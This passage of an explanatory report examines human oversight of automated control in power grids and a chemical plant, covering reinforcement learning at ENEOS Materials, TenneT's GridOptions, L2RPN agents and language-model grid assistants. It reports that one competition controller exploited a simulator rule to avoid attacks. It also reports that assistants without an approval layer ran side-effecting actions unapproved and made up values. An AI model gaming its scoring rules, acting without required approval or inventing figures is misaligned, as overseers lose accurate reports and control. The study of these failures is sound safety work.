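The panel found that substantial shunt reactor capacity was available but unused while the voltage rose. Reports differ on how strong its recommendation was. Power Magazine reports that the panel said TSOs should introduce automatic control of shunt reactors, while Enlit reports that it said they should analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. The panel's recommendations are voluntary.

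Automatic switching would have removed the delay that kept the operators from acting in time, but it needs careful design. The slower oscillation took about five seconds per swing and moved the voltage by up to 28 kV at one substation. A device that reacted within a second or two might have connected and disconnected its reactor with every swing, while one that waited a minute would have acted too late for the first trip. A delay of 10 to 20 seconds would have avoided both problems that day, though engineers would have to test it against other disturbances.

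The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but they do not establish that automatic reactors alone would have been enough. Red Eléctrica (2025) argues that reactors are not a suitable replacement for generators because they cannot adjust continuously. This is a fair technical point, but the company has an interest in making it, since it operates the reactors and blames the generators.

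The panel also recommends that renewable plants respond to voltage directly, that operators get a live view of reactive reserves, and that Spain keep its grid between 380 and 420 kV. Endesa, one of the generating companies, also wants the 420 kV limit, along with more reactors and fast electronic devices that continuously adjust reactive power.

Spain's most visible progress has been with renewable plants. The CNMC revised voltage rules that were more than 25 years old, Power Technology reports, and Red Eléctrica authorised the first renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025. A year later, 15 GW had permission, 46% of the 32.5 GW that could provide the service, according to *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026). The total had grown by 5 GW in three months, and Red Eléctrica was relying less on gas-fired plants to keep the grid within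 its limits.

These plants respond without waiting for an operator, so they should reduce the need for rapid manual switching. They do not automate the reactors themselves. Red Eléctrica says it has carried out or started many of the panel's recommendations. But in October 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reported the regulator's warning that nobody had ever fully tested the process for restoring power after a blackout.

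## A distillation column run by reinforcement learning at ENEOS Materials

Operators at a synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes because ordinary automation could not do it. Since 2022 an AI system has adjusted the valves directly. The operators could in principle take over again, since people had controlled the column by hand for years, whereas Spain's grid operators had about a minute to act on the rising voltage.

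The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, when JSR sold its rubber business to the ENEOS group and the business became ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, supplied the AI. Every performance figure comes from Yokogawa or its customer.

### Balancing level, heat and quality

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from a substance with a similar boiling point. Waste heat from other processes supplies some of the heat, and steam supplies the rest. Using waste heat saves energy, but the amount available varies. The operators had to use as much of it as possible while keeping the liquid in the column at a steady level, because swings could spoil the product. Rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature.

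Most control loops in a plant use PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, which sets the valve according to

*u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt*

where *e* is the current error (the gap between the measurement and its set point), the integral adds up past errors, and the last term reflects how fast the error is changing. Such a loop can try to hold the level, but nothing in the formula indicates how much level error is worth accepting to save steam. Advanced process control (APC) can weigh several aims by using a mathematical model of the process to give PID loops new targets. JSR had tried both. It told a government safety committee in March 2022 that outside disturbances and the unsteady heat supply had defeated them, according to the minutes, METI's *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第３回） 議事録* (2022). METI is Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which subsidised the project.

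Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, wrote in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that under manual operation the column had met its specifications most of the time, with occasional brief upsets. The results depended on the skill of whoever was adjusting the valves.

### Learning by trial and error

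In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually comes to prefer the actions that lead to higher rewards. It learns a policy, which is a rule for turning the current readings into an action. The aim is to maximise the total reward over time:

*G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …*

Here *r₀* is the immediate reward, *r₁* is the reward one step later, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Later rewards matter in a distillation column because the level takes time to respond to a valve.

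Engineers decide what earns a reward. Yokogawa's announcements do not give the formula, but a simple version might subtract one point for each percentage point of level error and two points for each tonne of steam. Saving half a tonne would then be worthwhile if it added less than one percentage point of error. The operators used to make this trade-off every 15 minutes, but now the engineers who write the reward make most of it in advance.

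Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018 from an earlier algorithm for robots. It changes the policy gradually by penalizing large departures from the previous version. The "kernel" part estimates how good a situation is from similar past situations. The "factorial" part splits the decision by valve. If four valves each had five possible moves, there would be 625 combinations but only 20 individual moves to evaluate.

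These features let the software learn from fewer trials. Kanokogi, in *Case study AI based autonomous control*, reports that FKDPP learned to run a simulated chemical plant with four valves and nine sensors in about 30 trials, whereas other reinforcement learning algorithms can take millions. Kanokogi is one of FKDPP's inventors and works for Yokogawa.

The software learns partly by making mistakes, so even 30 trials would be too many on a column full of flammable butadiene. The companies trained it instead on a simulator, which could simulate a month of operation in a day. Yokogawa had taken more risk with the air conditioning at its own semiconductor plant. Kanokogi says the AI experimented on the real equipment there for a day while production was stopped. It then kept refining its model during normal operation.

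JSR told the committee that the AI at Yokkaichi did not need to learn on site. This matters for oversight because staff can only vouch for behaviour they have reviewed. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) describes FKDPP as constantly learning, but in the deployment process it sets out, engineers train a model before installing it at the plant. The policy at Yokkaichi therefore probably stays fixed until engineers replace it.

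### From recommendations to direct control

JSR divided the project into steps, and the power to refuse passed from engineers to operators as the AI came closer to the valves.

| Stage | What the AI did | Who could refuse what |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Practised on a model of the plant | Engineers could reject a trained model |
| Review | Received live data and two years of past data | Engineers could send the model back for more training |
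| Recommendations | Proposed valve settings | Operators could decline to enter a setting |
| Direct control | Moved the valves | Operators could stop the AI |

The engineers built the simulator from design data and checked it against operating records. During the review, they looked at how the AI would have handled past problems and whether its behaviour was stable. They returned the model to training if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 Control Global article that Yokogawa sponsored. The checks also covered whether veteran operators were satisfied with the AI's instructions (Yokogawa, 2022).

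Using the AI as decision support in the third stage exposed two faults that had gone unnoticed in the earlier stages. Product quality varied too much, and the level at the bottom of the column swung too widely. The engineers analysed how the model behaved, improved it and chose the version with the least variation.

The accounts differ on how long this stage lasted and how much freedom the operators had. JSR, reporting a month after the first trial of direct control, said that operators had followed the AI's instructions for three months. The 2026 article says the stage lasted six months and that operators entered the settings they accepted. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would have had more than 8,000 chances to refuse in three months alone. Neither account gives the number of refusals, which would be the best evidence of whether operators were judging the recommendations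 or just copying them.

Under direct control, the operator no longer approved each move. The AI set the valve positions itself, rather than giving new targets to existing control loops as some optimisers do. The published accounts describe a way to stop the AI but not to veto a single move, so an operator who disliked one adjustment would apparently have had to take back the whole task.

### Thirty-five days without a takeover

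The AI controlled the column continuously for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. ENEOS Materials reports that no one took over manually and that all product met its specifications. JSR noticed that the AI tended to overshoot, but not enough to affect quality.

The lack of takeovers is weaker evidence than it seems. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators had a working way to stop it, but the callers were evidently unsure whether they were allowed to use it on their own judgement. They may also have known that the trial needed at least 30 days entirely under AI control to succeed, so stopping early could have made it fail.

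Yokogawa does not report what the callers were told or what the column was doing at the time. If the level was steady and a manager told them to use their own judgement, the calls show only that the callers were unfamiliar with the system. But if the level was drifting and the manager told them to wait, the manager held the authority to stop the AI.

After a scheduled maintenance shutdown, the companies resumed the test and ran it for most of a year. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the system. The AI had handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C and cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control.

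According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not apply to the whole plant. The emissions figure is the carbon dioxide that corresponds to that steam, so it is not an independent result. In the announcement, the companies do not give the tonnes of steam or say whether they adjusted for differences in production or waste heat supply. A large saving is plausible because the AI can adjust both valves at once, which the staff say a person cannot do, but the exact size is uncertain.

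Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said in 2026 that the system had been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model. The model changed during that time. Yokogawa said in 2023 that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, but it later described a new, more stable version starting in April 2022. Both statements can be true if the old model would still have worked. In the later account, Yokogawa does not say whether operators first tried the new version by entering its recommendations by hand.

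Four years is a good record for a production tool but gives little evidence about rare failures. A fault that occurs on average once every 16 months has about a 5% chance of not appearing in four years. Companies want serious accidents to be thousands of times rarer than that, so the plant's safety has to depend mainly on other equipment.

### The limits around the AI

The AI may move only two valves, and fixed rules limit what it can do with them. A rule outside the model can block an action regardless of its expected reward. The penalties the AI learns from only discourage an action, so it may still choose that action if the expected reward is high enough. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (2025), an academic review, also stresses the importance of building safety constraints into this kind of control.

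The software runs on a separate station that exchanges data with the plant's main control system. The existing alarms stayed active, as did the interlocks, which automatically block unsafe operations. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. Before the first trial, the companies planned how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned.

A bad policy cannot switch off the interlocks because they are outside the AI. They would still not count as independent protection if they shared a level sensor with the AI, and the companies do not say in their accounts which sensors the interlocks use.

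ENEOS, which was developing a different AI for another butadiene unit, told the same committee that its system was meant only for steady operation. The company had concluded that it had to make clear when the plant was not running steadily. It was also working on a way to show when there was too little training data for a reliable prediction. A similar warning at Yokkaichi would give operators a reason to step in before the level moved far from its target.

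Without one, they have to judge the AI mainly by its results. The staff say it sometimes makes valve movements that no human would think of, so an unusual move does not necessarily mean trouble. The current model keeps the level within 5% of its target, which gives operators a simple check. If the level leaves this range, they know something is wrong, but not whether the cause is the AI, the heat supply or a valve.

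The operators probably have some time to work it out. They used to leave the valves alone for about 15 minutes between adjustments, so the column would usually drift slowly if the AI simply stopped. A wrong move by the AI could leave them less time.

### Keeping the manual skill

One staff member was not worried about the AI because the plant could always "go back to normal DCS (distributed control system) operation". But that system had never been able to control these two valves automatically, so a person would have to adjust them again.

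Fewer people may be able to do this well over time. METI's *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook of subsidised projects, estimated that the AI would save about 70 person-days of work a year. With eight-hour days, that is roughly one minute for each of the 35,000 adjustments operators used to make each year. The labour saving is modest, but the operators also lose nearly all their everyday practice, the irony that Bainbridge described. JSR's production technology manager cited ageing experienced staff and a shortage of replacements as reasons for adopting such technology. The people who remember how to run the column by hand are therefore likely to be among the first to leave.

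The companies' accounts mention no test of the operators' manual skill and no schedule for practising it. The staff say that people can learn new techniques by watching the AI, which may be true of those who already know how the column responds. Someone hired after 2022 has had much less opportunity to learn this. ENEOS Materials' *スマート保安官民協議会 高圧ガス保安部会 進捗報告* (2023) proposed virtual-reality training to supplement experience, but the training was meant to prevent accidents in general, and the cost of producing the software was an obstacle.

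Kansai Electric, a Japanese power company in the same casebook, was more open about the problem. It feared that automating routine work would erode its staff's technical ability, while its response to accidents still depended on veterans. It had begun adding notes on the key points of each task to its manuals, alongside the steps. Such notes could help a new operator at Yokkaichi understand the column but would not provide practice in controlling it.

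Bainbridge recommended that operators practise manual control in each shift. If they ran the column by hand for half an hour in every eight-hour shift and used steam at the pre-AI rate during that time, the 40% saving would fall only to 37.5%. They could also practise on the simulator used to train the AI, including on faults that nobody would want to create in the real column. If they lost their manual skill anyway, the most likely result of an AI failure would be wasted steam, substandard butadiene or a shutdown, provided the interlocks worked.

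## Recommended switching plans in TenneT's grid control room

TenneT, the Dutch transmission system operator, gives its control room operators a tool, GridOptions, that recommends ways to reconfigure the grid when lines are likely to overload. The operators choose a plan and carry it out themselves, whereas the AI at Yokkaichi moves the valves directly. They normally have hours to decide because they choose the evening before the plan is needed. Limited information is a bigger problem than limited time, because they can choose only among plans that the software shows them or that they think of themselves.

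### Why splitting a substation can relieve a line

A line or transformer is congested when it would have to carry more power than it safely can. Under the N-1 rule, a line already counts as congested if the loss of another element would overload it. According to Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, operators may temporarily accept an N-1 loading of 100% to 120%, taking the risk that the other element fails and the line overloads.

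One remedy is redispatch, in which TenneT pays power stations to change their output. This takes time to arrange with outside companies. TenneT can also change the grid's topology, meaning which lines connect to each other. This uses equipment it already has and costs very little.

Power divides among routes according to their impedance, or opposition to alternating current. Operators cannot send power down a chosen line, but they can change the routes. Many substations have two busbars, heavy conductors that lines and power stations connect to. A switch called a coupler joins the two busbars, and opening it splits the substation into two separate junctions.

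Suppose solar parks deliver 120 MW to a substation and two lines carry it away. The first line has half the impedance of the second, so it carries 80 MW and the second carries 40 MW. If each line can carry 70 MW, the first is overloaded even though the two could carry 140 MW together. The operator opens the coupler, which leaves half the solar parks and one line on each busbar. Each line now carries 60 MW, but each group of solar parks depends on a single line. GridOptions would reject this split because the tool requires at least two lines or transformers on each busbar.

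### How GridOptions builds its list

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the tool's first version, which covers part of the Dutch 110 kV grid with nine controllable substations. A plan specifies how those substations are configured throughout the next day. The tool is AI in the broad sense of automated search, and its first version does not use machine learning.

The software first calculates the loading of every line in each permitted configuration, both with the grid intact and after each single failure. To save time, it uses an approximation that ignores voltage and reactive power. It considers only configurations with at most three open couplers, drops those that overload a line at the hour in question, and favours those that remain usable for many hours.

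It then combines configurations into plans for the whole day. Moving from one hour to the next has a cost

*C = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + w₄c₄ + w₅c₅*

The five *c* terms measure what operators want to keep low: line loading with everything in service, line loading after a single failure, the number of points in time at which anything is switched, the number of open couplers, and the amount of switching each change requires. The weights *w* set how much each term matters, and a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the plan with the lowest weighted total. Putting all the weight on switching produces a plan that leaves the grid unchanged, while putting it all on loading produces one that switches whenever that helps even slightly. The software uses multi-objective optimisation, drawing many sets of weights at random to find plans that suit different priorities.

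Many of the resulting plans are nearly identical, so the software groups them by the substations they switch. From each group it keeps the best plan on each measure, the plan with the best average, and a few that switch least often. Researchers call this a quality-diversity search because it looks for good plans of different kinds. The search leaves about 20 to 30 plans for a day, and TenneT's usual grid software checks these with a full calculation.

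Operators see the plans in a table that shows each plan's hourly loading and switching. They can also view the results for every possible failure, the exact switching steps and the switches they can't operate remotely. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%.

TenneT's first deployment gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans rather than a new list every day, because the calculation could take too long and operators would have had to study each unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. Developers would update the shortlist about once a month after reviewing new plans with the operators. The software recalculated only how each plan would perform the next day. The fixed list gave operators a better chance of understanding their options, but the best plan for an unusual day might not be on it.

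Other grid companies are at a similar stage. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a survey by Britain's electricity system operator, found partly developed tools in operation at 13 transmission system operators, with savings of up to $100 million. None of the tools could yet handle line loading, voltage and stability together, automatically and at scale, and their interfaces were underdeveloped for control rooms.

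### Three plans for one day

Suppose that, with all couplers closed, the worst single failure would push a line to 125% of its limit. The software offers three plans, illustrated below with invented figures.

| Plan | Changes during the day | Worst loading if the forecast is right | Worst loading with 20 MW of unexpected solar power | Worst loading with 50 MW of unexpected solar power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
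| A | 1 | 104% | 104.4% | 105% |
| B | 2 | 98% | 99.6% | 102% |
| C | 5 | 85% | 95% | 110% |

Plan C leaves the most spare capacity if the forecast is right or slightly wrong, but it depends heavily on the forecast because it sends much of any extra solar power down one line. Each of its five changes also adds wear and a small risk of equipment failure or human error. Plan A leaves a 4% overload after a failure, which an operator might accept for a few hours in exchange for switching only once. An operator who knows that a local solar park often exceeds its declared output would have good reason to choose Plan B.

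GridOptions calculates the first two columns of figures but not the last two. None of its five measures covers robustness to forecast error, so the operator has to judge that himself. He might also never see Plan B. If all three plans switch the same substations, the software keeps C for its low loading and A for its single change. It keeps B only if B has the best average or if few other plans in the group switch less often.

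### Whether a menu protects judgement

Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, argue that showing operators evidence for and against several options makes better use of their expertise than giving them a recommendation they can only accept or reject. The researchers expect this approach to make operators less likely to trust the software too much or too little.

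The argument is convincing where the choice depends on priorities. An operator who receives only Plan C has to accept five changes or look for an alternative, while one who sees all three plans can decide whether the extra room is worth the switching. But the difference between a menu and a single recommendation is smaller if the operator can ask for more. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes an assistant that gives one recommendation with its predicted effect and confidence. The operator can accept it, ask for an explanation or look for another action. This could work as well as a menu when the operator has several hours, but with five minutes there may be time only to accept.

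Giving operators several plans to choose from offers much less protection against a mistake that affects every plan. All the plans on the GridOptions list rely on the same forecast, so comparing them will not reveal an error in it.

The search can also miss the best options. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, using TenneT's data for one very congested day. They used an exact method to find all the best trade-offs between loading, switching, open couplers and time away from the normal configuration, where improving one measure would worsen at least one other. They found 83 such trade-offs, which operators could achieve through about 164 million different plans.

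The researchers then ran an evolutionary search, which repeatedly recombines and randomly alters a set of plans. The best version found nine of the 83 combinations. It found no plan that would have kept every line within its limit after a single failure. The exact method found several, including one that needed only one change during the day. An operator who saw only the evolutionary results could reasonably have concluded that switching would not solve the problem, and TenneT might have paid for redispatch unnecessarily.

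Groeneveld and colleagues did not test the search method that GridOptions uses, so the result does not show how many good plans GridOptions misses. Their exact method took under three minutes once the line loadings were available, which is fast enough for planning the next day. However, it allows at most three open couplers, ignores voltage and treats the forecast as certain. Operators should know these limits, because an empty list means only that no solution exists within them.

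The best evidence on how operators use the tool comes from Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, who tested it with all eight of its users. All eight completed a series of 11 small tasks, four of them without any help. They reported moderate trust, averaging 69 out of 100. Ratings of workload and usability were very favourable, but they came from only three operators, two of whom the researchers had chosen for their strong performance.

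The test included no case in which the tool proposed a poor plan, so it shows that operators can navigate the screens but not that they would notice a bad recommendation. The three operators who worked freely with the tool followed almost exactly the sequence its designers expected. This could mean that the interface is clear, but people who accept whatever they see would follow the same sequence. Jan Viebahn of TenneT co-wrote this evaluation as well as the account of the tool, the argument for menus and the evolutionary search study, so the evidence comes from a small group of people.

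### Watching operators decide

Koster observed eight operators over two half-shifts in a TenneT control room and spoke with four of them. During that time, the loading on a line rose to 110% of its limit, although the forecast had shown no congestion. The senior operator waited and looked for a backup plan. When the loading reached 120%, he simulated two switching options and rejected both because neither relieved the line enough. Redispatch would have been too slow. He finally isolated a section of the grid, knowing that this would remove the overload but leave the grid without N-1 security, and then arranged redispatch with two producers as a lasting solution.

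The operator found the cause only afterwards. A plant that had declared zero output was producing 70 MW. Any plan based on that declaration would have missed the problem, no matter how many alternatives were listed with it. But the operator clearly had effective authority, because he had time to test and reject two options, the means to carry out a third, and enough understanding to know its drawbacks.

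The operator's formal powers would have depended on the state of the grid. Koster explains that in an alert state operators ask producers to reduce their output, and can pay for a reduction if a producer refuses. In an emergency they can order the reduction. Operators must coordinate even routine switching with anyone working at the substation, since it could injure them.

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) draws on the observations. Operators thought aloud as they worked, and their reasoning depended on how much time they had and how reliable the forecast was. A day ahead, they have plenty of time but do not know which problems will occur. Closer to the moment, the forecast is more reliable but they have less time to decide. The researchers therefore designed a different pattern of cooperation between operators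 and AI for each stage.

| | Day-ahead | Intraday | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast uncertainty | High | Medium | Low |
| Operator's part | Compare different forecasts and look for a plan that suits several | Fix the parts of a plan that work and ask for improvements to the rest | Restrict the search to the affected area and choose |
| Software's part | Find plans for each forecast and test them against the others | Recalculate within the operator's limits | Search quickly within those limits |
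| Result | Families of plans for different situations | A set of plans to carry out in stages | One plan to use immediately |

The current version of GridOptions gives the operator information but takes none from him. The proposed design would let him set a condition, such as keeping one substation as it is, and have the software search again. This would give him some control over which plans the software leaves out, although in real time he would have to narrow the search without knowing which plans he was excluding. The day-ahead pattern would also help him choose between Plans B and C, because it tests each plan against more than one forecast.

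In this design study, the researchers produced interaction diagrams and a prototype interface but did not measure whether operators using them made faster or better decisions. Real time is also not always the period of low uncertainty they describe. The operator in Koster's example could see that the line was overloaded but did not know why, and the cause would affect how long the overload was likely to last.

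### Agents that run a simulated grid alone

Other researchers leave the operator out. In the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) challenges, associated with the French TSO RTE, a software agent controls a simulated grid and tries to prevent a blackout. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) traces several standard techniques to the 2019 competition, including training on easier tasks first and doing nothing until a line's loading passes a threshold. Newer benchmarks, such as *MARL2Grid-TR* (2026) by Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, divide the work among several agents.

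The 2026 challenge came from AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. Leyli-abadi and colleagues' conceptual framework for the project includes a human decision-maker, an interface and continuous monitoring of the AI, but the challenge tests only the agent and the grid.

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller entered in a competition. The controller proposes actions, simulates the next ten minutes for the promising ones and selects the one with the lowest predicted cost. It kept the simulated grid running for a full week in 189 of 208 final test scenarios.

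The researchers had also tried machine learning in earlier versions. A learned program that suggested extra actions did not detectably improve results, and the best learned method of ranking actions only matched their hand-designed one. A policy that chose actions directly, without comparing simulations, performed worse after training than before. The researchers limit this finding to the models they tested. The finding still matters for operators because a simulation gives them a predicted loading they can check, while a learned policy may give them only an action.

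The score can be misleading. It combines operating costs with the use of renewable energy, and the controller's score fell from 72.93 in the validation round to 64.39 in the final, even though it completed five more scenarios in the final. The controller also exploited a rule that stops the simulated attacker from disconnecting a line in a region where one of the attacker's possible targets is already out of service. To prevent attacks, it kept one such target disconnected in each region. In a separate set of 764 test runs, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed scenarios from 679 to 706. On a real grid, an attacker could choose another line and take advantage of the missing backup.

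The score does not depend on whether an operator could understand an action, object to it in time or take over afterwards. The rules allow one substation change and one line change in each of three regions every five minutes, so up to six changes can be made at once. The controller makes 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds. An operator who had to approve all six changes would have less than five minutes to do so, while Johnsen and Park suggest that a critical situation can require ten.

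## Language-model assistants for grid operators and the approval step

An operator who wants to know what would happen if a line failed that evening normally has to open the right program, choose the data, enter the settings and read the results. Several grid companies and laboratories are building assistants that let operators ask in ordinary words. Unlike GridOptions, these assistants use a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which is trained on huge amounts of text. Language models sometimes produce convincing but false statements, so designers leave the calculations to other software and may require a person's approval before certain actions run.

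### From a question to a simulation

Suppose the operator types, "Will anything overload at 18:00 if we lose the northern line?" The assistant sends the question to the language model with a list of available tools. The model returns a short structured instruction that names a tool, such as a line-failure simulation, and gives its inputs, in this case the line and the hour. Conventional software runs the simulation and returns the results to the model, which either requests another tool or writes an answer. The simulator does the physics using the inputs the model chose, so if the model picks the wrong hour, the results will be correct for that hour but will not answer the operator's question.

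Engineers at RTE, the French transmission system operator, have connected language models to its own simulator. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a connection that provides 34 tools for tasks such as loading a network, changing it and calculating power flows. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to other software. A simulation can produce more results than the model can process at once, so the software first filters out limit violations it treats as unimportant. The full results remain available, but an operator who reads only the summary relies on the filter to keep every violation that matters.

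Other researchers train language models to propose changes to the grid. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a model that writes proposed actions in a fixed format. Existing grid software can check these actions before anyone carries them out. Approval matters more here because a mistake could affect real equipment.

### What control rooms were using by late 2026

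The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid, began testing an assistant called Genie in 2025. Genie checks requests to take lines and power stations out of service, mostly for maintenance. According to Latitude Media, one part scans the requests and their free-text notes for discrepancies, another finds similar past outages, and a third writes a nightly report. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's own account by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, says that Genie's suggestions would be advisory and that operators would keep the final decision.

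CAISO and its supplier, Open Access Technology International (OATI), have described the project's progress differently. CAISO's chief executive, Mainzer (2025), still called it a pilot at the end of that year in *ISO 2025 Year in Review*. Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, writes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that it is now live in production. Khuhro was reporting on a 2026 conference panel that OATI organised, where Gopinathan presented CAISO's work. It is therefore plausible that CAISO staff use Genie every day, but the performance figures come from OATI, which sells it.

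A second CAISO tool estimates whether each area of the western grid will have enough generating capacity the next day. CAISO was still testing it as of 20 May, according to slides from its *RC West Summer 2026 Readiness Meeting* (2026). Khuhro describes a live display of capacity margins, so the tool may have entered service after that meeting.

Khuhro reports that each night Genie analyses more than 500 outage requests in under eight minutes, or about one a second. Staff previously spent some 40 hours on each day's 700 or so requests, or about three and a half minutes per request. These figures are not directly comparable because people still review the requests afterwards, and Khuhro does not say how much of their time Genie saves or how many problems it misses. When the audience asked about missed problems, the panel's answer included keeping humans as a second line of defence. This can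 catch what Genie misses only if reviewers also examine requests it did not flag, which reduces the time saved.

The US national laboratories' assistants appear to be at an earlier stage. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) introduced eGridGPT, which combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid. By June 2026 the project had an alarm dashboard that runs on a utility's own computers. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) names no utility that uses it and lists several obstacles, including confidentiality agreements that keep grid data from AI developers and security rules that keep utilities off the cloud.

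Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a group of AI agents that run established simulation software and explain the results. The laboratory tested the agents on standard grid models and does not report using them in a control room. Larson (2026) writes in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that GridMind supports research under the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which also funds AI tools to help grid operators in real time.

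RTE's system is not yet in operation either. In early tests, some on grids as large as RTE's, an agent completed a multi-step analysis of line failures, but Picault and Goubet had not yet measured how often it succeeded. They want critical actions to require a person's approval.

Utilities also need to be able to check what an assistant did. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read ...".

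### A layer between the model and the simulator

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant that keeps such a record and restricts what the language model can do. Their prototype uses a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid with 35 connection points and 46 lines. The model can only request a tool or write an answer. Everything it produces passes through a separate program, the governance layer, which enforces four rules:

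- Only the nine tools on an approved list can run.
- The assistant can take only a limited number of steps per request, normally five.
- No action with side effects can run without the operator's approval.
- Every number in an answer must come from the simulator, the database or the checked inputs.

When the model proposes an action with side effects, the layer suspends it and shows the operator an approval prompt. The operator has to confirm the action in a separate step on the screen; typing "yes" in the chat does not count. Each approval works only once and normally expires after 300 seconds. It covers one user, one session, one tool and one exact set of inputs, so if the model changes an input after the operator agrees, it needs a new approval.

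The researchers define side effects broadly, as changing the state of the system, sending notifications or starting an outside process. Only three tools in the prototype require approval, and none of them operates a switch on the real grid. One simulates a line failure, and the other two start forecasts.

To keep the model from inventing figures, the layer gives each result a label such as F1. The model writes the label in its answer, and the layer replaces it with the value, unit and time. If the model writes a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows a plain summary of the results. But the layer does not check the surrounding words, so the model could describe a line at 97% of its limit as comfortably loaded.

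A number from the simulator can also be wrong. The simulator divides the country's measured demand equally among 20 points on the grid. If the total were 6,000 MW, each point would get 300 MW, whether it represented a large city or a rural area. The assistant could then accurately report the simulator's result for a line whose real load was very different.

### The rules held, but the model still made mistakes

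Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 test tasks, including routine questions, requests with missing data and attempts to trick the assistant. They ran every task three times with each of four language models, and the four rules held in all 1,416 runs. The models were small enough for a grid company to run on its own computers.

In a separate series of 590 runs with one of those models, the assistant chose the right tool and inputs in 96.5% of ordinary requests and succeeded in 93.7% of all tasks. The layer was needed because the model tried 15 times to use a tool that was not on the list. The layer's checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds, while a typical answer took about two seconds.

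The researchers then tested the system without the layer. In another test, they kept the layer but replaced the language model with a simple program that used fixed rules to match requests to tools.

| Three runs of each task | Full system | Without the layer | Without the language model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Runs with an unapproved side effect | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Runs over the step limit | 0 | 8 | 0 |
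| Answers with all numbers supported | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 | 199 of 199 |
| Ordinary requests completed | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |

Without the layer, the model carried out the action in all 45 runs that should have required approval. In 36 of them, the user had asked for that action and nothing in the software made the model wait. The result shows that an approval step has to be built into the software, not that the model defied anyone. It is more worrying that the model without the layer answered with made-up values in all 30 runs where the requested data were missing.

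The last column makes it unclear how much the language model contributes. The simple program could choose only one tool, so it failed every request that needed two. It completed 96% of single-tool requests, compared with 94% for the language model in the 590-run series. But the researchers generated the requests from templates, which suits a program with a fixed vocabulary. Real operators would phrase their questions in more varied ways, so the language model would probably have a larger advantage.

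The 1,416 runs without a violation are good evidence, but the tests relied on the assumption that the layer was sound. The simulated attackers could manipulate requests, data and services but could not tamper with the layer. A programming error in the layer could still allow a violation, as could a more capable model that found a way around it. As a next step, Mylonas and colleagues suggest formal verification, which would use mathematical proof to check the layer.

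### What an approval proves

If the approval layer works correctly, every action that runs was first shown in a prompt and approved by someone. A complete record of approvals would give investigators more evidence than FirstEnergy's handwritten logs did, but it would not show whether the person who approved an action understood it.

In three of 60 ordinary approval runs, the model proposed simulating the loss of one line when the request had named two. The layer correctly held each proposal until it had consent. An operator who approved such a proposal without noticing the missing line might have learned that the grid could survive losing one line and concluded that it could survive losing both. At that rate, an operator who handled 20 proposals in a shift would see one wrong proposal on average, and the 19 correct ones would encourage him to stop checking.

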